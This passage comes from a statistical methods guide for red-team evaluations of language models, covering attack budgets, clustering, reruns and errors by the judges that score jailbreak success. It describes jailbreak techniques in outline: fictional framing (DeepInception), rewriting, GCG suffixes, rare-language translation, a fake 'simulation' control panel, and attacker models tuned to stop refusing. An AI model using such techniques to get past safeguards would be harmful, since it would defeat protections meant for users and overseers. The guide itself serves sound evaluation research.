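The two correlations also differ greatly in precision. The correlation across models uses 15 models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.02 to 0.81, and just includes zero. One of the 15 is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate of 3.2% is low because a spending limit cut its runs short. If the limit also shortened its runs without an attack, this model raised the correlation. The correlation within models uses 21,532 runs, which would give a standard error of about 0.007 if they were independent. They reuse the same tasks and attacks, so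 the true standard error is larger, but probably still far smaller than that of the correlation across models.

Comparing runs of the same model still mixes different tasks. Average success rates ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task, and step limits ranged from 20 to 60. If the longer tasks were harder to attack, that difference could hide a real effect of length within each task. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task would be a stricter test.

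INFUSE provides a second estimate of the correlation between capability and attack success. Across 16 models, attack success correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with an interval from about −0.68 to 0.25. Combining this with the competition's −0.31, as if the two studies measured the same thing on different models, gives −0.29 with an interval from −0.61 to 0.11. This interval is narrower than the one from INFUSE alone, but it still includes zero.

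Not all the model families in INFUSE follow the pattern Anthropic's models showed in the competition. The larger Llama and Gemma models had lower success rates than the smaller ones, but the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models had a higher rate (25.7% against 20.9%). GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, three times that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

A correlation that disappears within groups is informative only if the within-group estimate is precise. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) found a correlation of 0.545 across image classifiers between a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input and their predictor of its performance on new data. Within two broad families of only 15 and 16 models, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.18, and neither was significant. Combining the two gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.54, so the correlation within families could be zero or about as strong as the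 overall one. Mahbub and Biswas did report power for their main results, which was at least 96.6% with 27 models and 99.7% with 44, for true correlations of 0.7 or more. Red-team studies that compare models could easily report their own power in the same way.

### Stronger trends from wider ranges

Correlations between capability and attack success can be much stronger when the success rates cover a wider range. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had 22 language models, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, attack 29 target models, for more than 600 pairs. Each attacker ran up to four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 tries got a harmful answer, and each pair's score came from its best method.

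Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rate rose with its MMLU-Pro score, with a Spearman correlation above 0.84. Attacks succeeded less often against more capable targets, and a curve fitted to capability alone accounted for 83% of the variation. That figure excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability predicted. Excluding the worst-fitting models makes any fit look better, but Panfilov and colleagues report the exclusion openly and suggest that unusually strict safety training explains these models' robustness.

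They then modeled success as a function of the gap between the two models' capabilities. Both the success rate and the MMLU-Pro scores go through the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The median fit across targets, again leaving out the early Llama models, is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

For an attacker and a target with equal scores, this predicts a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the prediction falls to about 8%.

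Allowing 25 tries helps produce such clear trends. If tries are independent, a success rate of 0.1% per try becomes 2.5% over 25 tries, 1% becomes 22%, and 10% becomes 93%. Targets that would nearly all tie at zero after 50 single attempts therefore get clearly different scores. But the result then applies to a persistent attacker and may not hold for single attempts.

Very low rates are still a problem in this design. With 50 requests, the measured rate can change only in steps of two percentage points. The logit of zero is also undefined, so a researcher must adjust or drop any pair without a success before fitting such a line. Choosing the best of several methods also raises low rates. If four methods each had a true rate of 2%, the highest measured rate among them over 50 requests would average about 4%.

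A narrower range of capabilities also weakens a correlation, even when the underlying relationship is the same. For example, halving the spread of capability would turn a correlation of −0.70 into about −0.44. The targets ran from small open models to o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, while the competition tested only models its organizers described as frontier systems. The strong trend among the targets is therefore compatible with the competition's −0.31.

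The 600 pairs are not independent, because each attacker appears in up to 29 pairs and each target in up to 22. If one attacker is unusually good for reasons unrelated to its MMLU-Pro score, it raises the success rate in all of its pairs. Treating the pairs as independent could make standard errors about five times too small. The correlation for attackers has a sample size of 22, so a coefficient of 0.84 has a confidence interval from about 0.64 to 0.93. That is still strong evidence that more capable models are better attackers, although the 22 attackers come from only five model families.

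Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each target, which holds the target's safety training constant while the attacker changes. Neither the competition nor INFUSE could do this when comparing models. A researcher can test such a trend across all the pairs by reshuffling the capability scores among the 22 attackers while keeping each attacker's results together. Reshuffling the 600 pairs individually would make the p-values far too small.

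## Repeated attempts, stopping rules and uneven attacker effort

Attempts against a single model can depend on one another, just as Panfilov's pairs of models did. Attempts that share a prompt, template or attacker tend to succeed or fail together because some prompts, templates and attackers work better than others. Formulas for independent attempts then give standard errors and p-values that are too small. Differences in the number of attempts can also create associations where none exist.

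### Forty prompts with ten attempts each

The team in the running example ran 400 different prompts once each. Suppose it had instead run 40 prompts ten times each and again recorded four successes. The value of those 400 attempts depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. The ICC is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of success, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. With m attempts per prompt, the variance of the measured success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

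design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing 400 by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally precise.

| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 276 |
| 0.33 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

If the four successes come from four different prompts, the estimated ICC is about zero. If they all come from one prompt, the estimate is 0.33, and the standard error of the 1% success rate doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

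The design effect applies in full to predictors that are the same for every attempt on a prompt, such as prompt length. It hardly affects predictors that vary at random between attempts on the same prompt, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

Suppose all four successes come from the longest prompt. A permutation test that treats the attempts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0000004. The correct test reshuffles the lengths among the 40 prompts and keeps each prompt's ten outcomes together. The p-value is then 2/40, or 0.05, the same as with a single success among 40 attempts, and no property of the prompts could give a lower one. If two prompts had produced two successes each, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/780, or 0.003.

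Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering in ordinary benchmarks. For a math test that asks the same questions in many languages, the standard error that accounts for clustering was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies an ICC of about 0.28 for ten versions of each question. For a reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05.

Even a tiny ICC matters when each cluster is large. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, each of 40 scenarios received 200 attempts, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, we would expect at least one success in about 27 of them, but only 13 had any. The estimated ICC is lowest if the successes were spread as evenly as possible across those 13 scenarios. It would then be 0.007, which still gives a design effect of about 2.5. The 8,000 attempts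 therefore provide at most as much information about the overall rate as about 3,200 independent attempts.

Extra attempts per prompt soon add little precision. Miller works through a case in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving an ICC of one third. A second attempt per prompt cuts the variance by a third, six attempts cut it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. At that ICC, 40 prompts can't give more precision than 120 independent attempts, however often the team runs them.

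### Fifty attackers and 88% of the activity

Attempts can also cluster by attacker. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successes. If those 50 had been equally active, each would have made nearly 4,800 attempts. An ICC of just 0.001 between attempts by the same person would then give a design effect of about five, and the standard error of the overall success rate would be more than twice what it would be if attempts were independent.

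Some participants reused one successful idea many times. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks that each spanned at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. All 63 came from one person, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each.

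A researcher who correlated success with the use of simulation language would treat those 63 successes as independent, although they are closer to one discovery applied 63 times. The same problem can also arise with 400 different prompts. If three of the four successful prompts in the running example were variants of one template, the study would have closer to two independent successes than four.

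### When the budget creates the association

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. A prompt, model or scenario that receives more attempts is therefore more likely to appear vulnerable, even if every attempt has the same chance of success.

Suppose a team suspects that long prompts work better, so it tries each of 20 long prompts 90 times and each of 20 short ones ten times. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 12 long prompts and two short ones will succeed at least once. The correlation between being long and ever succeeding is then 0.52, with a p-value of about 0.002. A repeat of the study would probably give much the same result, because the correlation comes from the extra attempts the team gave long prompts. It is not evidence that prompt length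 affects success.

Many automated attacks stop at the first success, which creates the opposite association. Suppose a team tries each of 40 prompts until it succeeds or reaches 90 attempts, again with a 1% chance each time. About 24 prompts will succeed, after 39 attempts on average, and the other 16 will use all 90. The Spearman correlation between the number of attempts and success will be about −0.88. This correlation is negative because attempts end at the first success, so it doesn't show that persistence makes attacks less likely to work.

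Stopping early also inflates the success rates of individual prompts, as it does when a whole study stops at a fixed number of successes. The 40 rates would average about 4.4%. Dividing all successes by all attempts avoids this bias and gives about 1% here. But if prompts differ in their true rates, the weaker prompts receive more attempts and lower the pooled rate.

Both artifacts can occur together when attackers choose their own targets. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 60% more attempts than Claude Opus 4.5. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between models, but the attackers may still have differed in skill or persistence.

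### Per attempt, within K attempts, or ever

Success per attempt, success within K attempts and the share of scenarios ever broken measure different things. The last depends on the attack budget each scenario received, so it can be compared between systems only if their budgets were the same.

The measures can also rank two systems differently. In the next table, attacks on System A have a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario. Attacks on System B have a 20% chance of success in one scenario out of 20 and no chance in the others.

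| Attempts per scenario | System A, scenarios broken | System B, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 5% |

System B is twice as vulnerable per attempt, but a persistent attacker can break far more scenarios on System A. A predictor of success per attempt may likewise fail to predict which scenarios eventually break.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, drawing 49 responses per prompt under each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some prompts less likely to succeed, but they gave others that had almost never worked a small chance on each try, and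 those chances accumulated over 49 tries.

They also criticize a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival called GCG. Huang and colleagues allowed their attack 392 responses per request but GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sampling 50 responses from Llama 2 7B, at a high temperature, for each of 160 unmodified prompts. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

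In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the budget reversed the ranking of two attack methods. They tested both on Vicuna-7B with 50 harmful requests. DeepInception wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and rewriting rephrases it repeatedly.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
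| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

The revised protocol also cut the number of starting points for rewriting, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal. The study did not repeat its runs or claim statistical significance, but the swing is large enough to show that neither ranking means much unless the budget used to produce it is also reported.

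In the competition, the success rate per attempt was 17 times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for Opus 4.5. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13, a ratio of less than three. This ratio is smaller partly because no model can be broken in more than 37 scenarios. Reflection found a similar gap between the two measures when Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but most scenarios eventually broke in areas such as cyberattacks and prompt injection, and fewer than half did in the biological and chemical areas, the only exceptions.

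The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K is exact only when attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than it predicts. When p is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty, attackers will break fewer scenarios than it predicts, as happened in Anthropic's coding test. Attempts that a judge wrongly counts as successes also accumulate, so these errors matter more as K grows.

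### Why successful attacks fail when rerun

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Many failed even against the model they had originally broken. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again, about the same share as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and some other less robust models.

Some successful attacks can be expected to fail when rerun, even if nothing has changed, because the first success may have been luck. Suppose 1,000 attacks include ten that work half the time and 990 that work 0.5% of the time. Trying each attack once gives about ten successes, five from each group. When the team reruns the successful attacks, only about 25% work again.

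Selection becomes less reliable as the number of tries grows. If the team tries every attack up to 90 times and keeps each one that succeeds at least once, it will keep all ten strong attacks and about 359 weak ones. If the team then reruns each of these attacks once, only about 2% will succeed.

The rerun rate also gives an estimate of the ICC. If attacks have an average success rate μ, a randomly chosen successful attack works again with probability

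μ + ICC × (1 − μ)

When μ is close to zero, the rerun success rate is almost equal to the ICC. A rate of 50% therefore implies an ICC of about 0.5 between repeated runs of the same attack, and a design effect of about 5.5 for ten runs. It also means most successes in the competition were not flukes, since an attack with only the average chance of success would almost never have worked twice. The estimate is rough because the rerun attacks were not randomly sampled from all successes.

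Red teams often collect attacks that broke an old model and replay them on a new one. An attack that worked once may fail on a second run, so a fair comparison requires rerunning the attacks on both models. If 50 of 100 such attacks succeed on the new model, the success rate appears to have halved, but the old model might also have resisted 50 of them on a second run. The same applies to attacks that transfer between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and the right baseline for those rates is the attacks' success rate when rerun on Opus 4.5, not 100%.

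Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting an attack as successful only if it passes ten evaluations in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across their 11 setups. The drop disappeared when they made the judge deterministic, so they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge. They used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves a rate by ten points. The criterion is also strict, since an attack that works 90% of the time passes ten in a row only 35% of the time. Reporting the share of reruns that succeed is more informative.

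### Equal budgets, whole clusters and time to success

The simplest remedy for budget artifacts is to give every prompt, model or scenario the same number of attempts and to continue after a success. If this is impractical, the team should record the stopping rule and every attempt, including failures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also recommend recording the number of parallel searches and the calls to helper models, because the same number of responses can take very different amounts of computation. With complete records, a reader can compare long and short prompts on their first ten attempts, even if the long prompts received 90 attempts.

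Complete records also let evaluators estimate the chance of success within K attempts without further testing. If c of n attempts on a scenario succeeded, and their order does not matter, the estimate is the chance that K of those n attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success. For example, a scenario with three successes in 200 attempts has an estimated 21% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues suggest plotting such estimates against the attempt budget to show whether the ranking of two systems changes as the budget grows.

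Reshuffling or resampling whole clusters, as in the permutation test over 40 prompts, accounts for dependence between attempts. If each attacker writes prompts of a characteristic length, attackers are safer units than prompts. Bootstrap intervals should also resample whole prompts or attackers, and they need several clusters that contain a success, just as ordinary bootstrap intervals need several successes.

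Clustered standard errors are an alternative, and software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates them. These standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. For small clustered datasets, Bowyer and colleagues single out a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

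Time-to-success analysis handles both unequal budgets and early stopping. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial before it ends, with the number of attempts in place of time and the first success in place of death. A scenario that has had no successful attack when its attempts run out is "censored", meaning its first success, if any, would come later.

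Suppose a team plans 100 attempts against each of ten scenarios. Three scenarios break, on attempts 5, 30 and 60, and the team abandons two others after 20 attempts each. At attempt 5, one of ten scenarios breaks, so the estimated survival rate is 90%. At attempt 30, one of the seven scenarios still under attack breaks, which lowers the rate to 90% × 6/7, or 77%. At attempt 60, one of the remaining six breaks, which lowers it to 77% × 5/6, or 64%. The estimated chance of breaking a scenario within 100 attempts is 36%. The raw share of 30% is too low because it treats the two abandoned scenarios as if they had survived all 100 attempts.

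A Cox regression tests a predictor by comparing each scenario that breaks with those still under attack at the same attempt number. The comparison therefore isn't skewed when a long prompt gets more attempts than others, such as 90, or when attempts stop after an early success. The standard method assumes that an attacker's reason for giving up is unrelated to the chance of later success. Attackers who can switch targets freely probably violate this assumption, because they tend to leave targets that look hopeless. Setting a fixed maximum number of attempts in advance avoids this problem.

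## Judge errors that look like associations

The calculations so far assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. But a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes would record an average of four successes in 400 attempts even if every attack had failed. Some errors of this kind only weaken an association, while others create one that is significant under the usual tests.

### How false successes come to outnumber real ones

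A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it records as successes. Its false positive rate is the share of real failures that it also records as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected recorded rate as

recorded rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

If the true rate is 0.5%, the sensitivity 90% and the false positive rate 1%, real successes contribute 0.45 percentage points and false ones 0.995. The recorded rate is about 1.4%, and 69% of the recorded successes are false. The same judge does much better on a weaker model:

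| True success rate | Recorded rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |

A defense that cut the true rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would lower the recorded rate only from 1.4% to 1.1%. Most recorded successes are real only if the false positive rate is lower than roughly the true rate times the sensitivity.

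### Errors that dilute and errors that create

Suppose the judge makes errors equally often on long and short prompts. The false successes are then a random sample of the failures, so they pull the AUC toward 0.5. When successes are rare,

recorded AUC ≈ 0.5 + precision × (true AUC − 0.5)

where precision is the share of recorded successes that are real. At a precision of 31%, as in the example above, a true AUC of 0.7 becomes 0.56. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 12,000 attempts instead of 3,300, because the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of 1/(precision × sensitivity). Missed successes that are unrelated to the predictor hardly change the AUC, but they leave fewer successes to analyze.

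Judge errors do more harm when they are related to the predictor. Suppose a team collects 1,000 long responses and 1,000 short ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. Long responses give the judge more text to misread, so its false positive rate is 2% for them and 0.5% for the short ones. On average, it records 20 successes among the long responses and 5 among the short ones. With those counts, the p-value is about 0.003 and length predicts recorded success with an AUC of 0.65, although there are no real successes to predict. A permutation test gives a similar p-value, since it only tests whether the recorded outcomes are related to length, and they are. A larger study makes the false finding look more certain. With ten times as many responses, the expected counts are 200 and 50, and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰.

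### Different judges, different definitions of success

A judge can only be wrong relative to some definition of success, and many studies do not state one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the evaluator model.

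The oldest method, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. Of the 50 final responses they reviewed from one of the models, 31 simply translated the request back into English. A study using keyword matching could correctly report that rare languages predict the absence of a refusal, but readers would probably think that rare languages predict harmful answers.

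Stricter definitions of success also differ. For severe requests, such as building weapons, Wan and colleagues counted a response as a success if it gave real steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not fully work. For fake news, they required content that could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke was a failure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separately scores whether a response legitimizes the harm and whether it enables it, then applies a rule specific to the type of hazard. Even with a fixed definition, the success rate depends on the cutoff. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

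### Measured error rates

Wan and colleagues also ran eight evaluators on the same responses. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to the request, using 520 requests per model. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successes. The table shows five of the evaluators, and its last column applies each one's error rates to a system with a true success rate of 0.5%.

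| Evaluator | Missed successes (of 48) | False successes (of 992 failures) | False share of recorded successes | False share at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes/no with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 17% | 66% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 18% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 31% | 81% |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 40% | 86% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 78% | 97% |

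The evaluator that agreed best with the human labels had a false positive rate of 0.8%, which would still make two thirds of the recorded successes on a well-defended system false. The human labels come from one person, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier, along with three small language models acting as judges, on 596 completions that three people had labeled. The published precision and sensitivity imply these counts:

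| Judge | Real successes recorded (of 270) | False successes (of 326 failures) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 0.6% |

The HarmBench classifier therefore has a false positive rate of 16% in one study and 0.6% in the other, with sensitivities of 97% and 56%, respectively. The studies used different human criteria and different responses. All eight of Wan's evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, so most of the failures were easy to recognize. Gao's completions came from many attacks and many models, and nearly half of them were harmful. A team can't assume that a judge's published error rates hold for its own data.

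Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which was 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier. This is reasonable only if successes are about as common as in the sample used to measure the precision. If the true success rate were 1%, a classifier with the error rates Gao measured would record about 17%. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 14%, but the classifier's precision at a true rate of 1% is about 6%.

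*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six evaluators on two human-labeled sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best one, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each answer. Its false positive rates on the two sets were 5.8% and 3.9%. The second set contains no refusals, which makes it harder than most red-team data. Precision was lower on that set because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. The JailbreakBench judge labeled 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of those it marked as successes were real successes.

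Many teams validate their judge on far fewer responses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used 100 responses labeled by three experts and reports false positive rates of 53.2% for keyword matching and 4.8% for a GPT-4 judge. The 4.8% rate matches 3 false positives in 62 failed attacks, which gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 13%. A sample of this size is enough to reject keyword matching, but not to show that the GPT-4 judge can measure a success rate near 1%.

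### Errors related to the model, the topic and the style of answer

Judge errors matter most in an association study when their rates vary with the predictor. Wan and colleagues found a clear case. By the human labels, attacks succeeded about equally often against Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). OpenAI Moderation recorded 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, a significant difference, while the HarmBench classifier recorded 4.4% and 1.9%, a difference in the opposite direction.

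OpenAI Moderation evaluates the response without the request. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, and 32 of these contained refusal phrases. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, so the flagged text named what the model was refusing to do. A team that used OpenAI Moderation to study which topics succeed would therefore find weapons overrepresented, mostly because of the judge's errors rather than the attacks. The HarmBench classifier made the opposite error, missing 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests.

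The style of the answer can have a similar effect. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged as harmful and presented them as dialogue from a thriller. The three language-model judges changed their verdicts in 41% to 60% of cases, and the HarmBench classifier did so in 1.5%. If role-play attacks tend to produce answers in this form, language-model judges like these would make role-play look much less effective than it is. Gao did not tune the judges' prompts, so better ones might reduce the problem.

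*MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard's verdicts with human judgments on conversations with five models. Raw agreement ranged only from 77% to 93%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B. A correlation between the models' recorded attack success rates and their capability would therefore mix differences in safety with differences in how accurately the judge labels each model's conversations.

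False positive rates also vary between prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million completions with two judges. One labeled 4.4% of them unsafe, and the other 0.3%. On the 20 hardest prompts, nearly all the recorded jailbreaks were false positives. These averaged about 1.4% of completions, and the rate differed from prompt to prompt. Sampling more completions per prompt would measure these rates more precisely, but the ranking of the hardest prompts would still mostly reflect the judge's errors.

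### False successes over many tries

When a study counts a goal as broken if any of several tries succeeds, a single false positive from the judge is enough to mark it as broken. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues give an example with a false positive rate of 1% and 50 tries per goal. If the errors are independent and no attack works, the judge will record a success for 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, of the goals. In a test with 200 attempts per scenario, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would make 18% of perfectly secure scenarios look broken. If the errors cluster on certain prompts, they affect fewer goals, but the judge will usually get the same goals wrong again when the team repeats the study.

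Automated attacks add to this problem when a judge guides the search, because an attacker that keeps whatever scores best will also keep responses that fool the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues therefore recommend using a different evaluator for the final count, but in two of their own attacks, the model that scored the results had also helped to write prompts or steer the search.

### Correcting the rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula

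If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the recorded-rate formula for the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges. It works well when the recorded rate is much higher than the false positive rate, but less well when the recorded rate is near zero, because it then subtracts one small, uncertain number from another.

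Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid test was positive for HIV in 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%). A validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 people without HIV.

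The same thing happens in the study with four recorded successes in 400 attempts. Suppose the judge was Wan's best evaluator, with a sensitivity of 81% and 8 false positives in 992 failures. The corrected success rate is then 0.24%. But the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%, and across that range the corrected rate falls from 0.8% to −0.7%. More attempts would not reduce this uncertainty, because it depends only on how many failures people have labeled. Reducing the standard error it adds to the corrected rate to 0.05 percentage points would take about 50,000 labeled failures.

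Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when the recorded rate is below the judge's false positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids impossible negative rates but makes the estimates too high on average. In a group-level analysis, it also creates ties among the best-defended models.

Correcting an association requires separate error rates for each value of the predictor, as Edwards and colleagues note for comparisons between groups. With the correct false positive rates of 2% for long responses and 0.5% for short ones, the corrected success rate is zero for both. With the average rate of 1.25% for both groups and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rates are about 0.85% and −0.85%, so the false difference grows from 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points.

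In one comparison of two models on exam questions, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same judge error rates to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler found PPI++ more stable. This method starts from the success rate in a human-labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the full data and on that sample. But a random sample of 200 responses at a 1% success rate contains about two successes, so small numbers remain a problem.

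### Having people read every recorded success

When successes are rare, a team can find the false ones by reading every response the judge marked as a success, without estimating the false positive rate. In the example with no real successes, people would read 25 responses and the association would disappear. Detecting the difference between the judge's false positive rates of 2% and 0.5% with 80% power would instead take about 860 labeled failures in each group. The running example has only four responses to read. If the one from the longest successful prompt turned out to be a failure, the AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.80 and the exact p-value would rise from 0.012 to about 0.07.

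The judge records any success it misses as a failure, so people should read a random sample of the recorded failures as well as the recorded successes. Suppose a judge records 50 successes in 10,000 attempts and people confirm 40 of those successes. The table shows what they can conclude with 95% confidence if they read a random sample of the 9,950 recorded failures and find no missed successes.

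| Failures read | Missed successes, at most | Share of all successes found, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 91% |

These limits are calculated from the probability that the sample contains none of k missed successes, which is about (1 − f)^k when people read a fraction f of the failures. Even if a sample of 300 contains no missed successes, the judge could still have missed more than twice as many successes as it found.

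An association study needs less than this. Suppose half of the 10,000 prompts are long, and 30 of the 40 confirmed successes come from that half. Missed successes could explain the difference only if there were at least 20 among the short prompts. Reading roughly 700 of the short-prompt failures and finding no missed successes would rule that out. Missed successes among the long prompts would only strengthen the association.

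Extra judges can narrow the search for missed successes. In Wan's comparison, at least one of the eight evaluators flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses, and those 122 included at least 45 of the 48 real successes. People could read every response that any judge flags and draw the random sample from the rest. A single missed success in a random sample of 1,000 from 9,950 judged failures suggests about ten in total.

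An audit can also focus on borderline responses, as long as it weights the results to represent the full data. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this with 250 responses from four experimental conditions, oversampling those near the judge's cutoff. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones changed the estimated success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, depending on the condition. None of the main rankings changed, but errors this large would overwhelm a comparison of rates near 1%.

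Human annotators also make mistakes. Gao had two annotators label 80 responses that had fooled the judges. In two cases, a polite refusal at the start misled one annotator, even though harmful text followed. At least two people should therefore read each recorded success, without knowing the judge's verdict or the predictor's value. Mixing the recorded successes with the sampled failures hides the verdict, and defining success before the reading starts keeps the raters from adjusting the definition to fit the cases.

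## Methods that draw more information from the same budget

A study of 400 prompts may have only four confirmed successes. The 396 failures add little information because they all have the same score, although some of those prompts probably came much closer to success than others. Researchers can try to measure how close each prompt came, or use information from outside the study.

### Grading the failures

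A judge that grades responses adds information mainly by separating the failures from one another. In the running example, a rank correlation compares 1,584 pairs, each with one success and one failure. If the judge gives the four successes different scores but every failure a zero, the grading adds only the six pairs among the successes. Scores that are mostly zero therefore add little information, and for the same reason they barely raise the ceiling.

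Grading helps more when many responses are partial answers. When Wan and colleagues compared cutoffs, counting scores of 3 or more as successes, instead of only 5s, gave 3.5 times as many successes. If the predictor has the same AUC at both cutoffs, a study using the lower one needs less than a third as many attempts.

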